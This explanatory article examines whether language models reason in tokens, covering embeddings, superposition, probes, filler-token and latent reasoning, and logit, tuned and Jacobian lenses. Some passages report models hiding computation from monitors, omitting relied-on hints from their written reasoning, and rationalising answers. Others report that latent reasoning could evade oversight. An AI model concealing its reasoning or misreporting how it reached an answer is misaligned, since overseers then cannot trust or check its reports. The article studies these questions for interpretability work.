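# Do Language Models Think in Tokens? What Word-Based Readouts Show and Miss

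## How a language model turns tokens into vectors and back

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are units from a fixed list, and each may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers one token at a time. After the model makes a prediction, the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model computes each prediction from the text entirely through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called vectors.

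Researchers disagree about how far those vectors stand for words. Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, the opening notes of a course on the inner workings of language models, argues that the concepts inside a model are not words but structures that stay the same when the language or phrasing changes. Other experiments have found word-like representations that carry part of a model's reasoning. Judging between these views requires a rough understanding of how a model works, which one example can provide. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the model gets to 8 by way of spiders, it does so in its vectors.

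### From text to vectors

Before the network runs, a program called a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens. Most current open models use some form of byte-pair encoding, which began as a method for compressing files. The procedure starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to its list as a new symbol, and repeats. In a toy example from *Large Language Models* (2026), "ab" is the most frequent pair and becomes a symbol. That symbol followed by "c" is then the most frequent pair, so "abc" becomes a symbol too. After many thousands of merges, most common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The procedure chooses tokens by frequency, so meaning affects the choice only in so far as people write often about what matters to them.

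The list is the model's vocabulary, and vocabularies have grown. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2, 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

The embedding matrix is a table with one row of numbers, a vector, for each token. The model first looks up the vectors for the tokens in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 4,096 numbers per vector and 32 layers (*VASAE*, 2026). If each of the eleven words in the spider prompt is one token, the prompt becomes eleven vectors of 4,096 numbers. At this point the vector for "webs" is the same as it would be in a sentence about web design.

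### What the layers add

The network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of it that most later work uses. Each text position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that after any layer

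vector = embedding + everything the attention parts have added so far + everything the feed-forward parts have added so far.

(A rescaling step before each part complicates this a little.) The value of the vector at one layer and one position is an activation.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For a given position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, and these weights sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by the head's own matrix and adds the result to the stream. The last position in the prompt starts with only the embedding of "is", so any information about legs and webs has to reach it through attention.

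The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a simple non-linear function to each number and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as having one set of weights that detects a pattern in the stream and another that is the vector it adds when it finds that pattern. A good deal of factual recall seems to happen in these feed-forward parts. For the spider prompt, attention might gather "animal", "spins" and "webs" at one position, a feed-forward part might add something that stands for a spider, and a later one might combine that with "legs" and add something that favours 8. This is a plausible account rather than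 a trace of this particular computation, though replacing the spider component with an ant component does change the answer to "6".

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

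Choosing a token discards the scores for the other 128,255. But attention at the new position can still use activations from all the earlier positions, so more than the chosen token carries over to the next step. Layer 20 at the new position, however, can use only what the earlier positions had computed by the end of layer 19. A result that first appears in the last layer can therefore reach the early layers of the next step only through the chosen token, which is one reason writing out its reasoning can help a model.

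### What the design leaves open

Only the embedding and unembedding matrices have a row per token. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the predicted probabilities, which doesn't require the activation at layer 15 to resemble any token's row. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So none of the 4,096 numbers has a fixed meaning on its own. The embedding and unembedding also represent tokens differently. In a model with no layers, the embedding followed directly by the unembedding has to predict the next token, so given "Barack" it should raise the score of "Obama" rather than return "Barack". Elhage and colleagues also found that in their larger models both matrices mostly use a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free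 for other information.

However, the architecture might encourage a model to keep its intermediate results in the format of its output. Because the stream is a sum, the final scores are a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues show that, if we ignore the rescaling, we can multiply the output of each attention head and each feed-forward part by the unembedding matrix separately and add the results. Anything an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and so raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. But a layer can also add a vector that only later layers use, and whose direct effect on the scores is negligible or cancelled by a later component. The architecture allows both, so experiments are needed to determine which one trained models use, and for what.

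### Concepts as directions

If single numbers in an activation mean nothing, something else has to carry the content. The usual candidate is a direction, a line through the space of possible activations. The idea is older than transformers. In early word vectors, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", as though there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, state the general hypothesis in two parts. The dot product of the activation with a concept's direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum:

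activation ≈ a₁ × direction₁ + a₂ × direction₂ + a₃ × direction₃ + …

At the end of the spider prompt, the sum might include a large amount of "spider", some "number of legs", some "a numeral comes next" and many smaller terms. Some of these terms may have no everyday name, since a concept here is any unit of information the model reuses across contexts. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Linear methods work for many concepts, but there are well-documented representations that no single direction captures.

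A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, far too few for one per token, since Llama-3.1-8B has 31 tokens for every dimension. But if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks make use of this. They trained networks to compress five features, meaning properties of the input, into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They use "superposition" to mean storing more features than there are dimensions.

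Representing more concepts than a vector has dimensions causes interference between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works this out for three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the directions represent "spider", "Tuesday" and "Spanish", and only "spider" is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative values to zero, as many networks do, gives exactly the right values of 1, 0 and 0. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. So the scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for language, where most texts have nothing to do with most topics. The idea that large models work this way is widely held but still a hypothesis.

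Superposition also makes the directions hard to find. To find them without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers mainly use the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a model's activations. Its first half turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, and its second half rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, each scaled by its number. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total of the numbers, and the second penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero. The learned directions are the autoencoder's features, and people label them by looking at the texts on which each is active. Unlike a lens, which gives an activation a score for every token, the method doesn't use the vocabulary. Its results still need checking, because Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from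 their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

When researchers know which property they are looking for, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts that property from activations. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks, of designs older than the transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training pairs was in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained on pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the information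 apparently came from ready-made word vectors, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when the networks started from random ones.

A failed probe also proves little, because the feature may still be present. In another example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. No linear readout explains more than half of the variation in either feature, however rarely the two occur together, but a simple non-linear readout recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare.

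Showing that a model uses information in an activation requires changing the activation and observing the output. An ablation removes a direction or component. A swap replaces one concept's direction with another's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two kinds of evidence in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took an existing truth probe, split the activations into sparse autoencoder features, and ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features from both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, while ablating features that only the probe relied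 on flipped 6% and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Over five repeats with resampled data, the gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller, 10.5% against 5.9%, so the probe-only features had some effect but were a poor guide to what drove the answer.

Interventions can mislead too. A large effect may mean only that the edit damaged the model, which is why Tiwari and colleagues included random features and checked that the output was still a valid answer. If an edit has no effect, another part of the network may have compensated for it.

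Swapping one representation for another can show whether a model is using information that is present in its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which a model read a Spanish passage and either continued it or named a famous author who wrote in that language. "Spanish" was readable from the activations in both tasks. Replacing the "Spanish" representation with the "French" one changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The continuation therefore did not depend on the representation that could be read out as a word, and the model must have also held the language in some other form.

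## Four claims behind "the model thinks in tokens"

In the Spanish test, the model used a word-like representation to name an author but not to continue the passage. Whether that counts as thinking in tokens depends on what the phrase means. It can stand for at least four claims:

- A: The text a model writes on the way to an answer is its reasoning.
- B: Every activation is a guess at the next token.
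- C: The concepts a model reasons with silently lie in directions tied to words in its vocabulary.
- D: Words can express everything that matters inside the model.

If B were true, C and D would follow, because a list of tokens with scores would completely describe an activation that held only a guess at the next token. C and D don't imply B, because a direction tied to a word can represent something the model isn't about to write. A implies very little about the inside of the model. If all the reasoning happened in the written text, there would be no silent reasoning for C to describe, and the arithmetic behind each written word could still take any form. Neither C nor D implies the other. A model might reason in word-like directions but handle grammar and layout in some other way, which would make C true and D false. Or describing each activation might take a whole sentence, with no single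 token matching any part of it, and then D could be true and C false.

A and B can both fail while C holds, as in the spider prompt. The model writes no steps, so its reasoning isn't in the text. Its answer depends on the "spider" direction, which isn't a guess at the next token, "8". This case refutes A and B as universal claims, but either could still hold in most cases.

### Dots in place of reasoning steps

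Most chatbot users would probably assume claim A or something like it. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) describes the written reasoning of current models as a scratchpad where they put down ideas in English to keep track of them. Writing out steps makes models more accurate. The content of the steps may help, or the extra tokens may help simply by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Replacing the steps with meaningless filler tokens can separate these explanations.

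Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer (four layers, 34 million parameters) on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model has to decide whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every column. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first column and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. With twelve three-digit strings and no intermediate tokens, the model got 66% right, which is close to guessing on this data. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it got 100%.

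Dots can help because the model computes a full set of activations at each one. At one dot it can add the first and second strings, at another the first and third, and so on through the pairs. In the next layer, it can search at each dot for a third string that completes the pair, and at the answer position it then checks whether any search succeeded. To test whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained model and retrained only its last attention layer, giving that layer access to fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

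However, the model learned this only from special training data. Half of its examples had to show written steps that break into independent parts, like the pair sums. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the puzzle. Training on steps that depend on one another, as the steps in human reasoning usually do, failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better on ordinary questions with filler than without it. So in 2024 there was little sign that deployed models used filler to compute, although the result showed that a transformer could.

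By 2026 large models could use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting filler, either dots or counting sequences, between a question and its answer. The prompts included five worked examples with the same filler. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek and from 18% to 36% for Kimi. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to 72%, but it rose only from 21% to 24% when the model had to recall two facts and add them.

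The benefit of filler varies a lot between models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave thirteen models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 percentage points on nested arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication, while Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, gained nothing on either. In another test, they told Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. The filler raised the share of odd products it caught from 33.5% to 44.5%, with no loss of accuracy on the other problems. Nothing in the text showed that it was checking for odd products.

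These gains are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems, and some of them may not come from work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues stopped Qwen's filler positions from attending to anything before them, the filler still helped on one version of the multiplication task. Extra tokens also shift positions and attention, which might help in ways unrelated to hidden reasoning.

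Brauer and colleagues have better evidence that the filler in their tests held intermediate results. They multiplied the activations at the dots by the unembedding matrix and checked which number scored highest. For a question like "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

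They also checked that the model used this content. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced what the model had computed at the dots for the second question with what it had computed there for the first. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The model gave that answer only 13% of the time, so the replacement was far from fully effective, but it moved the output towards one particular wrong answer, which damage alone would not do.

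Here the text contains no reasoning, but the activations contain intermediate results that a reader can recover as tokens, so claim A fails while claim C appears to hold. The tasks make this outcome likely, though, because each was built around an intermediate value that is a number or a name.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also reason without choosing any tokens between the question and the answer. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built such a system, Coconut, from GPT-2. Coconut feeds the last layer's activation, which they call a continuous thought, back in as the next input instead of picking a token and looking up its embedding. They first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, starting from the first step, and graded it only on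 the remaining text.

They tested it on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through statements of the form "every yumpus is a rempus". The results included two controls that used the same staged training but no continuous thoughts:

| Between question and answer | School maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5% | 76.7% |
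| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens, with staged training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, with staged training | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Hao and colleagues proposed that a continuous thought can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the most probable of four options after the first thought had a probability of 0.33. After the second thought, the model gave 0.87 to an option that followed from one of the other three. This looks like a search that explores several paths at once. But the two controls did nearly as well on the logic puzzles, which suggests that most of the gain came from the staged training. The continuous thoughts added much only on the maths problems.

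Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached a similar view after retraining Coconut and a related system, CODI, on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without the continuous thoughts. The researchers then trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with continuous thoughts, so that all three modes had learned from the same data. Direct answers matched continuous thoughts to within half a percentage point on logic. On school maths, continuous thoughts beat direct answers by at most 6 points, and written steps beat continuous thoughts by 3.5 to 29 points.

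The models did need some of their continuous thoughts for the maths problems, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they scored Coconut's continuous thoughts against the vocabulary, 30, 40 and 70 ranked near the top in the right order. Across the models, they recovered a full expected calculation in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, and less often when the answer was wrong.

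*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) argues instead that Coconut's continuous thoughts act mainly as placeholders, partly because they lie far from the embeddings of all the tokens. That distance is compatible with decoding them into tokens, because a vector can be far from every token's row and still have a much larger dot product with one row than with the others. The placeholder account fits the logic puzzles well. The calculations decoded on maths problems give some support to C, but the models had learned from written solutions. Continuous thoughts also come from the last layer, where token scores are easiest to read. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the start might not use a format so close to words.

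### What the written steps leave out and what they add

Ordinary written reasoning can also differ from the computation behind it. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the prompt, checking that it affected the answer, and then looking for any mention of it in the written reasoning. According to Brauer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often left out hints they had relied on, with disclosure rates frequently below 20%, though much higher in some settings. Arcuschin and colleagues found in the same year that models also rationalise their answers to realistic comparison questions with no planted hint. In a 2026 experiment summarised by Baherwani and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues decoded the final answer from a model's activations long before a monitor could detect it in the text. For those questions, at least some of the later writing was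 not needed to reach the answer.

Even when tokens carry the reasoning, people may not be able to read it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in a short sequence of special tokens that have no meaning in any human language.

So the text isn't the whole of the reasoning, and sometimes it's a poor guide to it. But there is a good argument for a weaker version of A, that the text is part of the reasoning on hard problems. The argument rests on how many steps a model can take one after another. Only a chosen token can carry a last-layer result back to the early layers, so a 32-layer model can use at most 32 layers in a row before it writes its first token. Adding 100 dots to the input allows more computation in parallel but doesn't lengthen that sequence. If the model writes 100 tokens of its own, a chain of results can run through 3,200 layers before the answer begins. Those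 tokens have to vary with the problem, because dots that are the same every time can't carry a result back.

Mathematical results support this. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer of fixed depth, with or without a reasonable number of dots, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that can be split into many parts and solved at the same time. Researchers believe that some basic problems fall outside this class, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected. A transformer can solve those if it writes a long enough chain of steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a sharper result for a simplified transformer on the parity problem, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The transformer can solve it with a written chain about as long as the string, but with dots alone it needs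 a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length.

Real models show a similar dependence on what they write. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, removing the word-like part of the activations hurt maths performance much less when the model wrote out its steps. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, argues that the limit on serial steps leads models to write their intermediate results in the text, especially on the hardest tasks. Brauer and colleagues cite a related 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that when a task requires written reasoning, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor without a lot of help.

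But this defence of A depends on the architecture. A model that reuses its layers can take more serial steps without outputting tokens. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes one built by Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland. It has eight layers, and the middle four can run repeatedly before the model outputs a token. With 25 passes, it works like a model with 2 + 4 × 25 + 2 = 104 layers. It solved about 28% of a set of elementary maths problems, against about 4% for OLMo-7B, a conventional model with twice as many parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also reports that benchmark performance improves with more passes.

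In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", also the name of the Maryland approach, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this could make Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, and quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. How much of its reasoning Astra does in text would depend on how many extra steps it takes between tokens. But if more models adopt the technique, even the weaker version of A will hold for fewer tasks.

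### Planned rhymes and early recall

Claim B is close to the truth in the last few layers, where the model prepares its scores for the next token, but it describes earlier layers badly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the model's next-token prediction with the top tokens in the paper's own readout, which ranks tokens by an activation's average effect on what the model writes now or later. The two almost never matched in the early layers. Agreement rose slowly through the middle layers and jumped only in the last few. Because the readout also includes effects on later tokens, it would sometimes miss the next token even if B were true, so a test that changes the activations is more convincing.

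Rhyming verse requires planning, because a poet has to choose the words before a rhyme to fit it. The model read the line "The soldier marched into the night," and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the readout already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped the "fight" direction for the "light" direction, the word before the rhyme changed too, and the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

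After the swap, the model wrote a word that leads up to "light". If the direction had been a guess at the next token, the model should have written "light" immediately. So the activations included a plan for a later word, and the model used that plan to choose an earlier one. The effect may not occur in every model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a failed attempt to repeat the poetry experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. The review attributes the failure to a possible mistake in the replication or to the model being weaker.

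A defender of B could loosen it to say that each activation is a guess at the next several tokens. That would cover the rhyme, but it fits badly with how models recall facts. In the review's example, a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current word with the previous one to identify the person, and its feed-forward layers then retrieve facts about him, including basketball and Chicago. The model hasn't yet processed "plays the sport of", so it has no way to determine which of these facts it will need, if any. At "of", attention picks out the sport, and most of the other retrieved facts never appear in the output.

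The model might still state those facts in some other continuation, and the review suggests that this is why a readout based on output words can find them. If many parts of the network use "basketball", it helps to have one standard direction for it, and in some contexts using it just means saying the word. If B covers anything the model could write at some point, rather than only what it will write next, it is more or less the same claim as C. Even this broader claim doesn't cover everything, since models can also track the length of a line without any number appearing in the readout.

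A is therefore at best partly true of hard tasks, and B describes only the layers nearest the output. The open questions are C, whether models do their silent reasoning in directions tied to words, and D, how much of what matters inside them has no verbal form.

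## How a lens turns an activation into a list of words

To test claim C, that models reason silently in directions tied to words, researchers need to know which direction matches which word at each layer. The unembedding matrix provides these directions only for the last layer. A lens extends them to earlier layers and uses them to score every token, and researchers then read the highest-scoring tokens. The main lenses differ in what they do to the activation before applying the unembedding matrix.

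### The logit lens

The simplest option is to do nothing. A blogger with the pen name nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 as the logit lens ("logits" are a model's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities). If h is an activation and W is the unembedding matrix, then

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling step that the model applies to its last activation. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

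An explanatory article, *J-Space* (2026), tries this on a version of the spider prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. From layer 15, the top tokens are at first generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The model may have had no representation of a spider before layer 26, or it may have had one all along, in a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't associate with the word. The logit lens can't distinguish these cases because it relies on the assumption that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer. That assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change anything, but poor near the start.

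### The tuned lens

An obvious repair is to learn a correction for each layer. Nora Belrose and colleagues did this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which adds a matrix A and a constant vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(A·h + b))

The tuned lens has a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer, trained on a large body of text so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes it very good at predicting the model's output from an early layer, but bad at showing the steps the model takes to get there.

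For example, suppose that in texts about animals' legs, the "spider" component of an activation is always either 0 or 1, and a later layer adds "8" whenever the component is above 0.5. Then "spider" at the early layer always goes with "8" at the end, so the best-fitting map learns to turn "spider" into "8". The lens gives "8" even though the activation so far contains only "spider". *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* makes the same point about linear regression in general, which captures a concept along with whatever later layers usually compute from it.

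The tuned lens has a different problem in the earliest layers, where the learned matrix has almost no effect and nearly all the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from b. Since b is the same for every input, it can raise the scores of tokens that are likely in general, but it carries no information about the particular activation.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens also applies a matrix at each layer, but the matrix comes from measuring how the rest of the network transforms small changes in that layer's activation.

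Take an activation at some layer and position, increase one of its numbers by a tiny amount, and run the remaining layers. Every number in the last layer's activation will change slightly. The ratios of those changes to the original nudge, for every pair of numbers, form a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. (Software gets the same matrix more cheaply by working backwards from the last layer, with one pass for each number in the final activation.) The J-lens averages these matrices:

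J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over many prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Each layer has its own J. Gurnee and colleagues computed theirs from a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The J-lens avoids the tuned lens's problem in the made-up case because it uses derivatives. Raising the "spider" component from 1 to 1.01, or from 0 to 0.01, doesn't cross the threshold of 0.5, so the later layer's output of "8" doesn't change. The derivative is therefore zero, and the J-lens doesn't turn "spider" into "8".

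Averaging separates the words a model could output from the words it is about to output. In the original spider prompt, strengthening "spider" raises the score of "8", but only because the prompt is about the number of legs. The same change might raise the score of "Muffet" in a nursery rhyme and "Man" in a film review. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix these local effects with the general one, which is that strengthening "spider" makes the word "spider" more likely. If the change raises the score of "8" by 0.5 in 10 out of 1,000 contexts and the score of "spider" by 0.1 in 600 of them, the averages are 0.005 for "8" and 0.06 for "spider", so the general effect is twelve times as large.

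The average also covers later positions, so the lens can pick up a concept that the model might mention several words later. This seems to matter a lot. The review notes that in Anthropic's own tests, versions of the J-lens limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, although they gave better readouts in some earlier layers.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model wrote the numbers, while the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done" along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". "Halfway" and "done" were in neither the prompt nor the answer. On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before "spider" appears in the logit lens. At layer 25 the J-lens shows "legs" and "claws" instead.

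### An example in two dimensions

The difference between the lenses is easiest to see in a model with two tokens and two numbers per activation. Leave out the rescaling, and let the unembedding rows be

spider = (1, 0) and web = (0, 1).

Suppose the activation at a middle layer is h = (0.2, 0.9). The logit lens takes the dot product of h with each row, which gives 0.2 for "spider" and 0.9 for "web", so its top word is "web".

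Suppose the remaining layers, on average, swap the two coordinates. Then J·h = (0.9, 0.2), so "spider" scores 0.9 and "web" scores 0.2, and the J-lens ranks "spider" first. The second coordinate stands for spiders at this layer, but the logit lens scored it as "web" because that is what it stands for in the last layer.

Multiplying W by J gives the token directions for this layer, called J-lens directions, which are (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "web". A token's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation. This remains nearly true in a real model. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, work through the algebra for a common type of rescaling, which multiplies each number by a fixed gain and divides them all by one positive quantity. The gains can become part of the token directions, and dividing every score by the same quantity doesn't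 change their order. So each token has one fixed direction per layer, and its rank depends only on dot products.

Directions also let us edit an activation. To swap "spider" and "web" in the example, we exchange the amounts of the two directions. This turns (0.2, 0.9) into (0.9, 0.2), and the J-lens then reads "web".

### The J-space

A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its J-lens directions can usually be combined to build any activation at all, in many different ways. To pick out the activations that a few words describe well, Gurnee and colleagues restrict the combinations. The J-space at a layer is the set of all vectors of the form

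c₁ × direction₁ + c₂ × direction₂ + … + cₖ × directionₖ

where each direction belongs to a token, no coefficient is negative, and k is a small number, usually at most 25.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, which would have to contain the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each. In the two-dimensional example with k = 1, the J-space consists of two half-lines, one for positive amounts of "spider" and one for positive amounts of "web". It contains (0, 0.9) and (0.2, 0) but not their sum (0.2, 0.9), the activation from the example, because that needs two tokens. It also doesn't contain (0, −0.9), which would need a negative amount of "spider". With larger k, the J-space is made up of cones instead of half-lines, one for each choice of k tokens.

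Any activation then splits into two parts. Its J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, here (0, 0.9), and the remainder is everything else, here (0.2, 0). For real models, an algorithm approximates the nearest point. The tokens the algorithm uses can differ from those at the top of the J-lens ranking, which often contains near-duplicates such as "spider" and "spiders" because their directions overlap.

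The limit of 25 is partly a choice, but it has some basis in measurement. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from more and more token directions until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took a median of about 25 directions. Even then, the chosen directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

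### Which lens finds the intermediate step?

Anthropic's comparison used six sets of prompts in which the model should compute a known concept on the way to its answer. The sets covered two-step factual questions, prompts in several languages, arithmetic with more than one operation, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and passages that evoke a concept without naming it. Every intermediate concept was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The researchers checked whether each concept was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k values, and combined the results into one score.

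The J-lens had the best score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions and the evocative passages, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on the couplets and evocative passages it found almost nothing. The researchers read the activation in those two sets at a line break or a full stop, where the next token has little to do with the concept.

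One of the two-step questions required the model to get from a planet, Mars, to its colour, red. The layer numbers here run from 0 at the start of the network to 100 at the end:

| Lens | What it applies before the unembedding | Top tokens on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | A map fitted to the final prediction | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
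| J-lens | The average Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The researchers also edited the activations to check whether the model uses the directions each lens finds. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping J-lens directions also changed the answer to the expected alternative more often, in all three sizes of Claude they tested. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's own next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worst, so the lens that best predicts the output does not seem to be the best at exposing the steps towards it.

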